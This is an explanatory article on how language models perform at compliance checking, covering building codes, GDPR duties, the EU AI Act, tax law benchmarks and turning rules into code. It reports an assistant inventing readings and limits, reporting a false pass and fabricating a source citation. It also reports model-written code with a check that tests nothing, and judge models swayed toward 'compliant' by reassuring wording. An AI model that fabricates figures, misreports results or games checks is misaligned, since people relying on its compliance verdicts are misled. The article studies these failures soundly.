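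Software built without a large language model can check a narrow set of rules well. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier system of this kind that found 98.7% of the violations of one chapter of the 2009 International Building Code, though about one in eight of its warnings was wrong. Extending such systems to other rules takes a lot of manual work, so researchers now have language models write the checking software.

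Much of the best recent evidence comes from Singapore, where *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ten real building rules. One rule requires each parking bay to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. Experts first turned it into a flow chart that adds what the rule's text leaves out. Bays on upper storeys are exempt, an object of unknown type triggers an alert, and a bay with a side of 10 metres or more is referred to a person because the drawing is probably wrong. The software compares the dimensions with the limits only after these checks.

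The flow chart doesn't specify how to measure a bay. The software could read the width stored in the object's data, but this value may be out of date. It could measure the outline on the floor, but some designers draw only the painted lines, which enclose no area. It could draw the smallest rectangle around the bay, but this overstates the width of a skewed one. If a column sticks into the bay, all four methods that Anand and colleagues compared give the wrong clear width.

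For each rule, experts also labelled the correct result for every relevant object in one building model. In ARCHER, one AI agent plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the labelled model and reports the mistakes, for up to 30 rounds. The finished program then checks a second building model. Its accuracy is the share of objects with the right label, and any object labelled by only the program or only the experts counts as an error. For example, a program that judges three of four bays correctly but misses the fourth scores 75%.

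Four language models averaged 47% accuracy when they wrote the program without a building model to test it on, and 85% with the full process. GPT-5.5 reached 97.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash, which a company can run in its own cloud, reached 95.4%. A compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B running on a single machine reached only 56%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they use the best-scoring version of the program from each run, which a company could not identify without the answers. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $4.59 per rule, excluding the experts' time. The test also treated each rule separately, although real rules can depend on one another.

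### Wrong limits and invented readings

A model can get even a simple limit wrong if it picks the wrong table. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, asked several models how much lighting power a US energy standard allows in a 500-square-metre bank. The answers included 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. Some models had used an appendix for rating a building's overall performance instead of the table of design limits. When a model passed the building's details to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's checking software, it consistently got the correct answer of 3,019 watts. This is only one question, but the highest answer was about two and a half times the permitted power.

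The same standard shows why the choice of units matters. Wan and colleagues note that its American edition sets one threshold at 25,000 square feet, while the metric edition sets it at 2,300 square metres, although an exact conversion would give about 2,323. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the metric threshold but below the American one, and converting the units accurately does not determine which edition applies.

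Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, recorded worse errors while building an assistant to monitor indoor air at a university in Abu Dhabi. At first they had a language model compare the sensor readings with published limits. In one answer, it reported volatile organic compounds at 0.64 parts per million, below a limit of 0.8. The real reading was 1.25 and the real limit was 0.102. The model had made up both numbers and reported a pass when the real reading was about 12 times the limit.

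In another case, the model correctly said that a fine-particle reading of 17.2 micrograms per cubic metre was too high, but it cited the US standard of 35, which the reading did not exceed. The reading was above the World Health Organization's daily guideline of 15. The model also described an air-quality score of 0 as good when 0 was the worst possible value. After the developers told it to cite the source of any limit, it invented another limit and attributed it to a real standard.

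Messi and colleagues then moved the comparison into ordinary code, which takes each limit from a stored record with its unit and source. The code doesn't compare values in different units, because converting ppm to micrograms per cubic metre requires the molecular weight, and "volatile organic compounds" covers many substances with different weights. If no stored limit is in the reading's unit, the system leaves the reading unrated.

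These errors come from a development log of a small, compressed model, so they don't show how often a current model would make them. The developers also didn't run a controlled comparison of the two designs. But the log shows that asking for a source does not reliably prevent invented limits.

### A stair that is two millimetres too narrow

Suppose a made-up standard says that the clear width of an escape stair shall be at least the value in this table, in millimetres:

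| People served | Stair serves one storey | Stair serves two or more storeys ᵃ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| 201 to 400 | 1,200 | 1,350 |

ᵃ Add 100 mm if the stair also serves a basement.

The standard defines clear width as the distance between the handrails. The stair serves 240 people on three storeys and a basement. The drawing is in inches and shows 61 inches between the walls, with a handrail that projects 2 inches on each side. The calculation is:

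clear width = (61 − 2 − 2) × 25.4 = 1,447.8 mm

required width = 1,350 + 100 = 1,450 mm

The stair is 2.2 mm too narrow, so it fails. Any one of these slips would pass it:

| Step | Slip | Comparison that results |
|---|---|---|
| Find the row | Uses "Up to 200" | 1,447.8 against 1,300 |
| Find the column | Uses "one storey", which has no footnote | 1,447.8 against 1,200 |
| Apply the footnote | Leaves out the basement | 1,447.8 against 1,350 |
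| Measure the stair | Ignores the handrails | 1,549.4 against 1,450 |
| Convert the units | Rounds 57 inches to 1.45 metres | 1,450 against 1,450 |
| Compare the numbers | Treats 1,447.8 as at least 1,450 | Right numbers, wrong verdict |

Ordinary software avoids the last two slips because it converts with the exact factor, doesn't round unless told to, and gives the same result every time. A language model produces the comparison as text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answer about the index numbers shows that this can fail even when the model has the right range. The comparison takes one line of code, which is worth writing even if a company never turns a whole rule into a program. Whether the authority will tolerate 2.2 mm is a separate question that the model shouldn't settle by rounding.

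The software can't detect the first four errors. If the model wrongly gives 1,350 as the limit, the software will calculate correctly from that number and pass the stair. The model should return the table, row and column, every footnote attached to them, the definition of the measured quantity, and the original units. A person should check these against the standard before the software runs the comparison.

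## Judging facts against the rule

Once the right limit for the escape stair has been found, it is easy to see that the stair is 2.2 millimetres too narrow. Many legal duties have no numerical limit. Article 32 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to protect personal data, so a model that has read the article correctly still has to decide whether the Lyon agency's measures were good enough, usually relying mainly on what the agency has written about itself.

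### Terms the law leaves open

Lawyers call words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "effective" open-textured, because they clearly apply in some cases and are open to dispute in others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Legislators often choose open-textured terms so that courts can decide case by case, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains. Better retrieval doesn't settle the disputed cases, because no document lists what is reasonable in every situation.

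*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* is too pessimistic about some compliance rules when it argues that nobody can break such a term down into well-defined factors. Article 32 lists what a company must take into account, including the state of the art, the cost of the measures and the risk to people. It doesn't set a weight for each factor, but a reviewer can check that an answer has dealt with all of them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) similarly suggests checking whether an open-textured argument addresses every required factor in the right order, with valid steps in between. An argument can pass these checks and still reach a conclusion that the regulator rejects.

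Models also differ in how they read open-ended wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five models on 56 rules written in ordinary language. Most read rules broadly by default, though this varied by model and rule, and the models disagreed about many of the rules in at least some scenarios. A company that chooses a model therefore also chooses, without realizing it, how strictly some of its duties will be read.

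### Human judges and models

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix the outcome once the facts are known, from standards (in a different sense from technical standards), which leave the decision-maker to weigh the facts. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-5 with 61 US federal judges on one rule and one standard, by giving the model the materials from an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on the judges in 2017 and 2018.

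In the case, a passenger is badly injured in a car accident and sues the driver. She would receive $750,000 for pain and suffering under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps the award at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. Under Wyoming's rule, the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's open standard, the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

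GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The published figures imply that the judges followed Wyoming's rule 77% of the time and South Dakota's open standard 45% of the time, averaged over the four versions of each, but this difference was not statistically significant in every analysis. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the expected answers called for it in 46%, and the shortfall was about twice as large under the standard as under the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges found the cap unjust and that the standard gave them more room to avoid it.

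These departures may not be errors. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. Posner and Saran think the standard may allow this. If so, GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows only that it always chose the conventional reading. Its score under Wyoming's rule is better evidence of accuracy, because that rule leaves no such choice. A company that asks a similar model about Article 32 may get the conventional reading every time and never learn that a regulator could reasonably read it differently.

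Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time, but older models were less reliable. GPT-4o gave it 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state under both legal tests, so it was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. All these results come from one case, in which a court had already settled the facts and lawyers had argued both sides. Compliance officers usually have to work without settled facts or arguments from both sides.

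### Company documents and the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the kind of documents companies write about their own products. The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires their providers to keep technical documentation. Very little of this documentation is public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 fictional excerpts.

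The model first described AI systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. For each system and one article of the Act, it then planned whether and how the system would break that article, and wrote an excerpt of documentation to match. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. They used five articles, on risk management (Article 9), data governance (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Much of the articles' wording is open to interpretation, such as Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

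Six annotators, ranging from law students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the median of the three scores became the answer key. Ten models then scored the same excerpts with the same articles and nearly the same instructions. Unlike the models, the annotators could consult other sources.

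The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared gap between the model's score and the median expert score. E is the average squared gap if the same two sets of scores were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. If D is 0.5 and E is 3.5, for example, kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.5, or about 0.86. Because the gaps are squared, a four-point miss counts 16 times as much as a one-point miss.

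| Model | Weighted kappa | Average lean (positive = more "compliant" than the experts) | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
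| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 | 0.69 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. That is a strong result, but a one-point difference can change the decision if a company releases products that score 4 and holds back those that score 3.

### Agreement with a median expert

The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one unusually strict and one unusually generous, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5, for a median of 5. A model that agreed with the dissenter would be given the maximum error of four points, even though the dissenter may have noticed something the others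 missed.

Because 0.863 and 0.651 are different statistics, comparing them doesn't show that the best model is more reliable than a lawyer. A median of three scores is also steadier than any one person's score, which makes it easier to match. The result does show that a model can come close to the consensus of several legally trained readers, but that consensus may not be right in law. When the experts scored the excerpts, no court had interpreted these articles, and the technical standards that will fill in the details were unfinished.

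The test also compared only the scores, so a model could give the right score without finding the breach. Finding the breach may be much harder. *Swiss-Bench SBP-002* (Uenal, 2026) asked ten models 395 questions on Swiss law and regulation. The models averaged 6.4% correct on questions that asked for the gaps between an organisation's practice and its legal requirements, compared with 69.4% on case questions, which mostly called for a choice such as approving or dismissing a claim. Uenal supplied no legal text, so the 6.4% is not a fair estimate for a model that is given the rule.

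Fictional excerpts may also be easier to judge than real ones. Annotators found most of them plausible, but a language model planned each breach, whereas in real documentation the problem may be something the engineers never thought to mention.

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared a compliance tool built on Claude Sonnet 4 with three practising lawyers. The lawyers rated 324 pairs, each matching one section of a system's documentation with one article of the EU AI Act or California's consumer privacy law, from 0 (compliant) to 5 (critical violation). The tool's scores correlated at 0.63 with the lawyers' median scores. They were within one point of the median in 94% of cases, but this figure overstates the tool's accuracy because low scores were common. The tool tended to score the more serious violations too low.

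### The lean towards "compliant"

In Marino and colleagues' test, o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on 1.7%. Five of the ten models tested leaned towards "compliant", and the other five were slightly stricter than the experts. The direction of the error matters in practice because reviewers check a false alarm again but usually stop investigating after a wrong "compliant".

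GPT-4o originally ranked the excerpts nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation with the experts of 0.842 compared with 0.856, but its scores were too high. When Marino and colleagues told it to be "harsh" and "critical", its upward bias shrank, but its kappa, its average gap and its ranking of the excerpts all got worse. A company with such a model might do better to keep the original prompt and raise the pass mark, after comparing the model's scores with its own lawyers' on past cases. The researchers did not test this approach.

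Reassuring language can make a model more likely to miss a breach of a rule. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B judge invented advertisements for cryptoassets against two open standards of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The model was 96% accurate on whether an advertisement was "fair, clear and not misleading" and 74% accurate on whether it would "deliver good outcomes" for customers. Sarkar then added short reassuring statements to advertisements that broke the standards, without fixing the breaches. Accuracy fell to 27% on the second standard but was still 92% on the first.

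These figures are rough because there were only 28 altered advertisements, the same model generated them, and Sarkar alone prepared the labels. The added statements were also claims of fact, which a judge who sees only the advertisement can't verify. But a reviewer of company documents has the same problem, because compliance files contain many reassuring statements even when nobody intends to deceive.

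Tests with blatant violations don't reveal this weakness. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, report that their system judged all 15 test texts correctly. One of the violating texts announced an embargo on essential medicines for civilians. On a scale from 0 to 1, every violation scored 0.05 or less and every compliant text at least 0.90. The researchers point out that these results don't show how the system handles a text that complies only in part.

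### Leniency in long rulesets

The number of rules in the prompt can also affect the verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 conversations between a user and an AI system. The models had to decide whether each conversation broke any of 57 rules, a simplified version of the rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each model judged all 57 rules in one call, and then each rule in a separate call.

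In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it was given the full list of rules. With the full list, verdicts on 65 to 79% of the rules changed significantly, depending on the model, and nearly all of these changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on matters of style, such as being concise, but all six models were also more lenient about a safety rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the AI.

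Liao and colleagues count a result as inconsistent when the overall verdict doesn't match what the separate verdicts imply. This happened in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. Part of that rise would occur even if the long list didn't affect the model's verdicts. If each separate call wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently of the others, 57 calls will produce at least one false violation in 68% of conversations. Comparing verdicts on the same rule inside and outside the list avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence of leniency. The study doesn't establish which verdicts are correct, though, so some of the lenient ones may be right.

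Making the models give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency in three models but increased it in two. Reinforcement learning worked better. When the researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B for overall verdicts that matched its own earlier rule-by-rule verdicts, inconsistency on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. This training rewards consistency, not accuracy, so it helps only if the rule-by-rule verdicts were sound. Rewriting the list to state which rules take priority and where exemptions apply also helped. Although a company can't rewrite the GDPR, it can tell the model how the provisions relate to one another.

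### One call per rule or one call for all

These results support using separate calls when a missed violation would do more harm than a false alarm. Liao and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which separate calls outperformed a single call when models checked work against a list of criteria. None of this research used statutes, whose provisions depend on one another much more than OpenAI's rules do.

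The main danger is splitting the law too finely. If a call contains only Article 34(1) of the GDPR, the duty to tell people about a high-risk breach, the model may report a violation that the encryption exception in paragraph 3 would excuse. Each call should therefore contain one complete duty, including its exceptions and every provision it cites, directly or indirectly. Liao and colleagues similarly included the rules that each rule referred to.

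Ordinary software can then combine the answers. In *ContextLens* (2026), the model judges only individual items, and fixed rules for each law determine the overall result. Under the GDPR's general principles, for example, violating one sub-rule is enough to be found non-compliant, and provisions with higher precedence override lower ones.

Such checks can cost little. Yang and colleagues compared a system's documentation with five laws in less than two minutes for about $3. The comparison produced 4,907 pairs of section and article. They filtered out the irrelevant pairs and sent the remaining 2,204 to the model in batches of 10 to 15. With more than 15 pairs in a request, the answers became shorter and less accurate. Small batches of related duties are therefore a reasonable compromise if the company first compares some of the results with those from separate calls. It should also check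 a sample of the pairs the filter removes, since any relevant article lost at that stage never reaches the model.

### Statements and evidence

However the company divides the calls, the model should separate what a document asserts from what it shows. Suppose the Lyon agency asks whether its handling of passport data meets Article 32, and its security file contains these entries:

| Entry in the file | What it supports |
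|---|---|
| "We restrict access to passport data appropriately." | Only that the agency thinks so, because the sentence repeats the legal test |
| "Only the four booking staff can open passport files." | A specific claim that someone can check |
| An export of the access settings, dated last week | Who had access on that date |
| Nothing about emailing files outside the agency | No conclusion yet, though the misdirected spreadsheet makes this the most important question |

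The prompt should let the model answer "no evidence" as well as "compliant" and "non-compliant". Otherwise the model has to report a pass or a violation even though the evidence doesn't mention emails. The prompt should also require the passage that supports each finding and the missing fact most likely to change the verdict.

A company can test for the lean by editing two of its own past documents. It can add a few reassuring sentences, but no new facts, to a file that its lawyers judged inadequate. The score should stay the same, and if it rises, the model is responding to tone. The company can also delete the fact that mattered most, such as the access settings, from a file that passed. The score should then fall, or the answer should change to "no evidence". If neither happens, the model was not relying on the evidence that convinced the lawyers.

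## Translating rules into code and logic

A company can have a model turn the rule, the facts or both into a program and let ordinary software compute the answer, instead of asking the model for a verdict. The software is often a solver, which works out what follows from a set of rules and facts. In Prolog, a programming language designed for this, someone might enter the rule that a notice needs reasons if it comes more than 72 hours after awareness, and the fact that a particular notice came after 80 hours. When asked whether that notice needs reasons, the solver searches for a proof that it does and finds one.

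A reader can inspect such a program line by line and see which lines produced the answer. The solver won't skip a condition or make an arithmetic error, but it can't check whether the program matches the meaning of the law or whether the facts are true. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a case in which a model from January 2024 wrote code that ran and looked right, but contained a check that passed without testing anything.

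### SARA, a test built from tax law

Much of the evidence comes from the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), which Nils Holzenberger and two colleagues released in 2020. They took nine sections of the US tax code, edited them to be self-contained and unambiguous, and wrote 376 cases. The task in 276 cases is to decide whether a statement about the law's effect is right, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The researchers also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and a solver using these translations gets every case right.

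Older models did badly on the tax amounts. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o got only 10% of them exactly right when it answered directly. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) raised the average score of models without extended reasoning from 19% to 76% by first having a model turn the statutes into formal rules and a calculator. But according to Kordjamshidi and colleagues, that test accepted any answer within 10% of the right amount, so an answer could be off by $1,400 on a $14,000 tax bill and still pass.

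### Three ways to calculate a tax bill

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used the 100 tax amounts and required answers to be right to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

- **Direct:** the model reads the statutes and the case and gives an amount.
- **Model-written rules:** the model translates both the statutes and the case into Prolog.
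- **Expert-written rules:** the solver loads the hand-translated statutes, and the model translates only the case, with five similar translated cases as examples.

With either Prolog method, the system gives no answer if the program fails or runs for more than ten seconds. In a stricter version, the model makes two attempts and the system accepts the answer only if both attempts agree.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per return |
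|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model-written rules | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Expert-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | Expert-written rules, two attempts | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Model-written rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Expert-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
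| GPT-5 | Expert-written rules, two attempts | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

Expert-written rules brought GPT-4.1 up to GPT-5's level. When these two models wrote the rules themselves, they gave fewer correct answers than when they answered directly, but also fewer wrong ones, because many failed programs became refusals. OpenAI's o3 gave 75 correct answers with its own rules, up from 56.

Models built for long reasoning were often worse at translating a case to fit the expert rules. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, got 78 cases right with those rules, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning distracts a model from the simpler task of imitating the examples.

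Requiring two methods to agree can remove errors but cause many refusals. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same amount both directly and with the expert rules, none of its accepted answers was wrong, but the system refused 53 of the 100 cases.

### What a wrong return costs

The last column of the table gives the cost of the mistakes. An overstated tax bill costs the amount overpaid. An understated bill costs 20% of the shortfall, the US penalty for a substantial understatement, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed. A refusal costs $270, which is what the average American spends to file a return.

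average cost = (overpayments + 20% of large shortfalls + $270 × refusals) / number of returns

For someone who owes $30,000, the possible results include:

| Answer | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $31,000 | $1,000 too high | $1,000 |
| $26,000 | $4,000 too low | $0 |
| $22,000 | $8,000 too low | $1,600 |
| Refusal | None | $270 |

These four results cost $2,870 in total, an average of $717.50. Jurayj and colleagues call this average the break-even price, because a company that paid for its system's mistakes would have to charge at least that much per return.

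The measure distinguishes systems with similar accuracy. With expert-written rules and one attempt, GPT-4.1 made eight errors and GPT-5 made nine, and each refused five cases. GPT-4.1's average of $247.99 comes to $24,799 for 100 returns. The five refusals account for $1,350, which leaves $23,449 for the eight errors, or about $2,931 each. GPT-5's total was $1,578, which leaves $228 for its nine errors after the same $1,350 for refusals, or about $25 each. The margin of error on GPT-4.1's average is $342, larger than the average, so one or two very large errors probably account for most of GPT-4.1's total.

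Requiring two attempts to agree cut the cost of GPT-4.1's errors from $23,449 to $228. The nine extra refusals added $2,430, so the check was well worth having. For GPT-5, the errors cost $228 with or without the check, and five more refusals nearly doubled the average cost. (In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues credit the $15.78 to the double check, but their results table gives it to a single attempt.)

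The formula understates the cost of underpaying tax, because it assigns no cost to a $4,000 shortfall even though the taxpayer still owes the money and may owe interest. A company that adapted the measure to Article 33 of the GDPR would need to set its own cost for each type of error, with a missed breach notice costing far more than an unnecessary one.

### When the amounts in the law change

Newer models need less help with the arithmetic. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues repeated the comparison using the expert-written rules, the solver raised GPT-4o's score on tax amounts from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1's only from 82% to 83%. On the yes-or-no questions, all 12 models did better without the solver.

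Some of the direct scores may come from memory. The researchers asked models to distinguish the original SARA text from several reworded versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o at most 29%.

When the amounts in both the statutes and the cases were changed, GPT-5's direct accuracy on yes-or-no questions that required a calculation fell from 98% to 73%, while its accuracy with the solver stayed at 95%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the false statements in the new questions were within about 5% of the right amount, which makes them hard to reject. GPT-4.1's accuracy still fell from 94% to 84% with the solver in the same test.

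### DeonticBench

Few companies have an expert translation of the rules they need, so *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to translate the rules as well as the facts into code. "Deontic" means concerning obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks: 5,314 questions on US state housing law, the 376 SARA cases, 300 calculations of airline baggage fees and 242 US immigration appeals.

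Most of the results come from small sets of tasks chosen for their difficulty. For tasks that ask for an amount, the score is the percentage of correct answers. Scores for yes-or-no tasks are also out of 100, but they give both answers equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one. The table shows the best score among eight general-purpose models.

| Domain | Hard tasks | Best direct score | Best score with a program |
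|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35 | 41 | 44 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 70 | 53 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 38 | 91 |
| Housing | 78 | 32 | 47 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 72 | 66 |

Programs helped most with baggage fees, where one price list covers every case, but only when the prompt included worked examples. The top score was 91, by o3, which scored 19 without examples. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the score of 44 for tax amounts has a 95% interval from about 29 to 60.

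Dou and colleagues also examined the programs for cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing, 94 to 97% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In immigration, that share was 77% without examples and 43% with examples, and programming bugs were almost as common in the runs with examples. For tax amounts, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the person's filing status, which accounted for 42 to 52% of errors. Baggage errors were mostly numerical. A company that automates housing checks should therefore have a lawyer confirm the choice of rule first. In tax work, the list of facts needs at least as much attention as the choice of rule.

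### Systems that turn regulations into checks

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn each provision into code with separate conditions for whether it applies and whether the company has complied. The code comes with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For each case, a model splits these questions into smaller ones about who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers them from the case description, and the code computes the verdict.

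The researchers scored how well each method identified the violated articles, using F1, which falls when a system misses violations or reports false ones. The code scored 91 out of 100 on the EU AI Act, 61 on the GDPR and 55 on Korea's privacy law. The best competing methods scored 88, 58 and 43, and Qwen2.5-7B without code scored 46, 44 and 29. These gains partly reflect how weak the small model is by itself. In two other tests, the system beat GPT-5 answering directly by only 1.3 points on telemarketing rules and 3.9 on SARA's yes-or-no questions.

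One of the Korean cases depended on when a company's duty to notify people of a data breach began. The company notified them soon after its investigation ended, but the police had informed it of the breach four months earlier. GPT-5 classed the notice as prompt, while Code-as-Auditor dated the duty from when the police informed the company and found a violation.

A second model call checks the code for gaps and errors. Results improved over about ten rounds of checking and then got worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the checking doesn't establish that the code preserves the meaning of the law.

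In *Compliance-to-Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much human preparation helps a model turn rules into code. They divided Chinese stock exchange rules into 1,159 units, each with a subject, a condition and a constraint, and wrote 307 coding tasks. Given only the raw text, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote code that passed every test on the first attempt about 53% of the time. This rose to 61% when it also had the experts' structure, and to 78% when it had their reasoning steps too. But 70% of the tasks only required filling in one or two missing lines. On the 58 tasks that required a whole program, the model passed less than 1% of the time with the raw text alone and about 60% with the structure and reasoning steps added.

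One rule restricts large issues of bonus shares if earnings would fall below 0.2 yuan per share afterwards. A model's code for this rule used the earnings per share before the issue. If a company earns 0.28 yuan per share and issues five new shares for every ten existing ones, earnings fall to about 0.19 yuan per share, so the restriction applies, but the code would not flag it.

Newer models do much better on tax forms, which spell out a calculation for each line. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn each line into a small function. They ran the resulting program on sample returns, sent any function that gave a wrong result back to the model for repair, and then tested the program on separate returns written by accountants. For 2025, GPT-6 completed 38% of returns without an error when it answered directly and 66% with web search. Its program completed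 95% correctly before repairs and 100% after. Judging by the percentages, the direct and program tests used somewhat different sets of returns, so the gap between their results is approximate.

### Article 33 in a few lines

The core of Article 33 looks simple when written as a program. In the version below, "require" reports a violation if its condition is false, and the program then continues.

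```
1  if not personal_data_breach: stop
2  require breach_documented
3  if risk_shown_unlikely: stop
4  require notice_sent and not undue_delay
5  deadline = time_aware + 72 hours
6  if notice_time > deadline:
7      require not feasible_by_deadline
8      require reasons_given
```

The Lyon travel agency noticed its misdirected email at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, so line 5 gives 9 a.m. on Friday. That addition and the comparison in line 6 are exact, at least once someone has decided to count 72 consecutive hours. Several of the inputs still need a person's judgement:

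| Input | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| time_aware | Whether the agency became aware when a customer complained, when an employee confirmed the mistake, or when a manager heard about it |
| risk_shown_unlikely | Whether the agency has good enough evidence that the stranger won't misuse the passport numbers |
| feasible_by_deadline | Whether the agency could have sent a notice in time, perhaps with some details to follow |
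| undue_delay | Whether the agency waited too long even though it met the deadline |

A model can propose an answer to each of these questions, while code handles the branches. *IMPROMPT* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) presents a programming language designed for this division of work. In its copyright example, the model judges whether a new work is "highly transformative", and the answer determines which question comes next. The verdict is still only as reliable as the model's judgements, and the code can make a doubtful judgement look precise.

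*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) found that models translate GDPR rules well when a clear event triggers them, but have more trouble with narrow exceptions and with duties that a company breaks by doing nothing. Article 33 has both, so lines 3 and 4 deserve the closest review.

### One wrong line

A mistake in a program recurs in every case that reaches the faulty code, while a model that answers each case separately may make a mistake in one and not in the next. Han and colleagues saw this with GPT-5.5's program for 2024 tax returns, which computed 91% of the individual lines correctly but produced only 35% of the returns without errors. The main cause was a mistake in calculating the refund on line 35a, which caused an error in every return with a refund.

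Suppose a model writes line 3 of the Article 33 program as "if not risk_likely: stop". This gives the same result as the original line when someone has assessed the risk, but not when nobody has, because many such programs, including those of Nguyen and colleagues, treat a missing fact as not established. With the original line, an unassessed breach still requires a notice, which is right because the company has to show that a risk is unlikely. The altered line stops the program instead, so if the company records 60 breaches in a year and never assesses 15 of them, the program will require no notice for those 15.

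A program can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as a value and referring those cases to a person. Because the program repeats the same error, someone who finds the faulty line can fix all later cases with one correction, and the company can rerun the old ones.

A program can pass a set of tests and still contain errors. The returns in Han and colleagues' final test used only about 73% of the program's branches, so a mistake in the rest could not have affected the score. The researchers also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions. They proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. The model was wrong in six of those, and the reference was wrong in the seventh, where it gave widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

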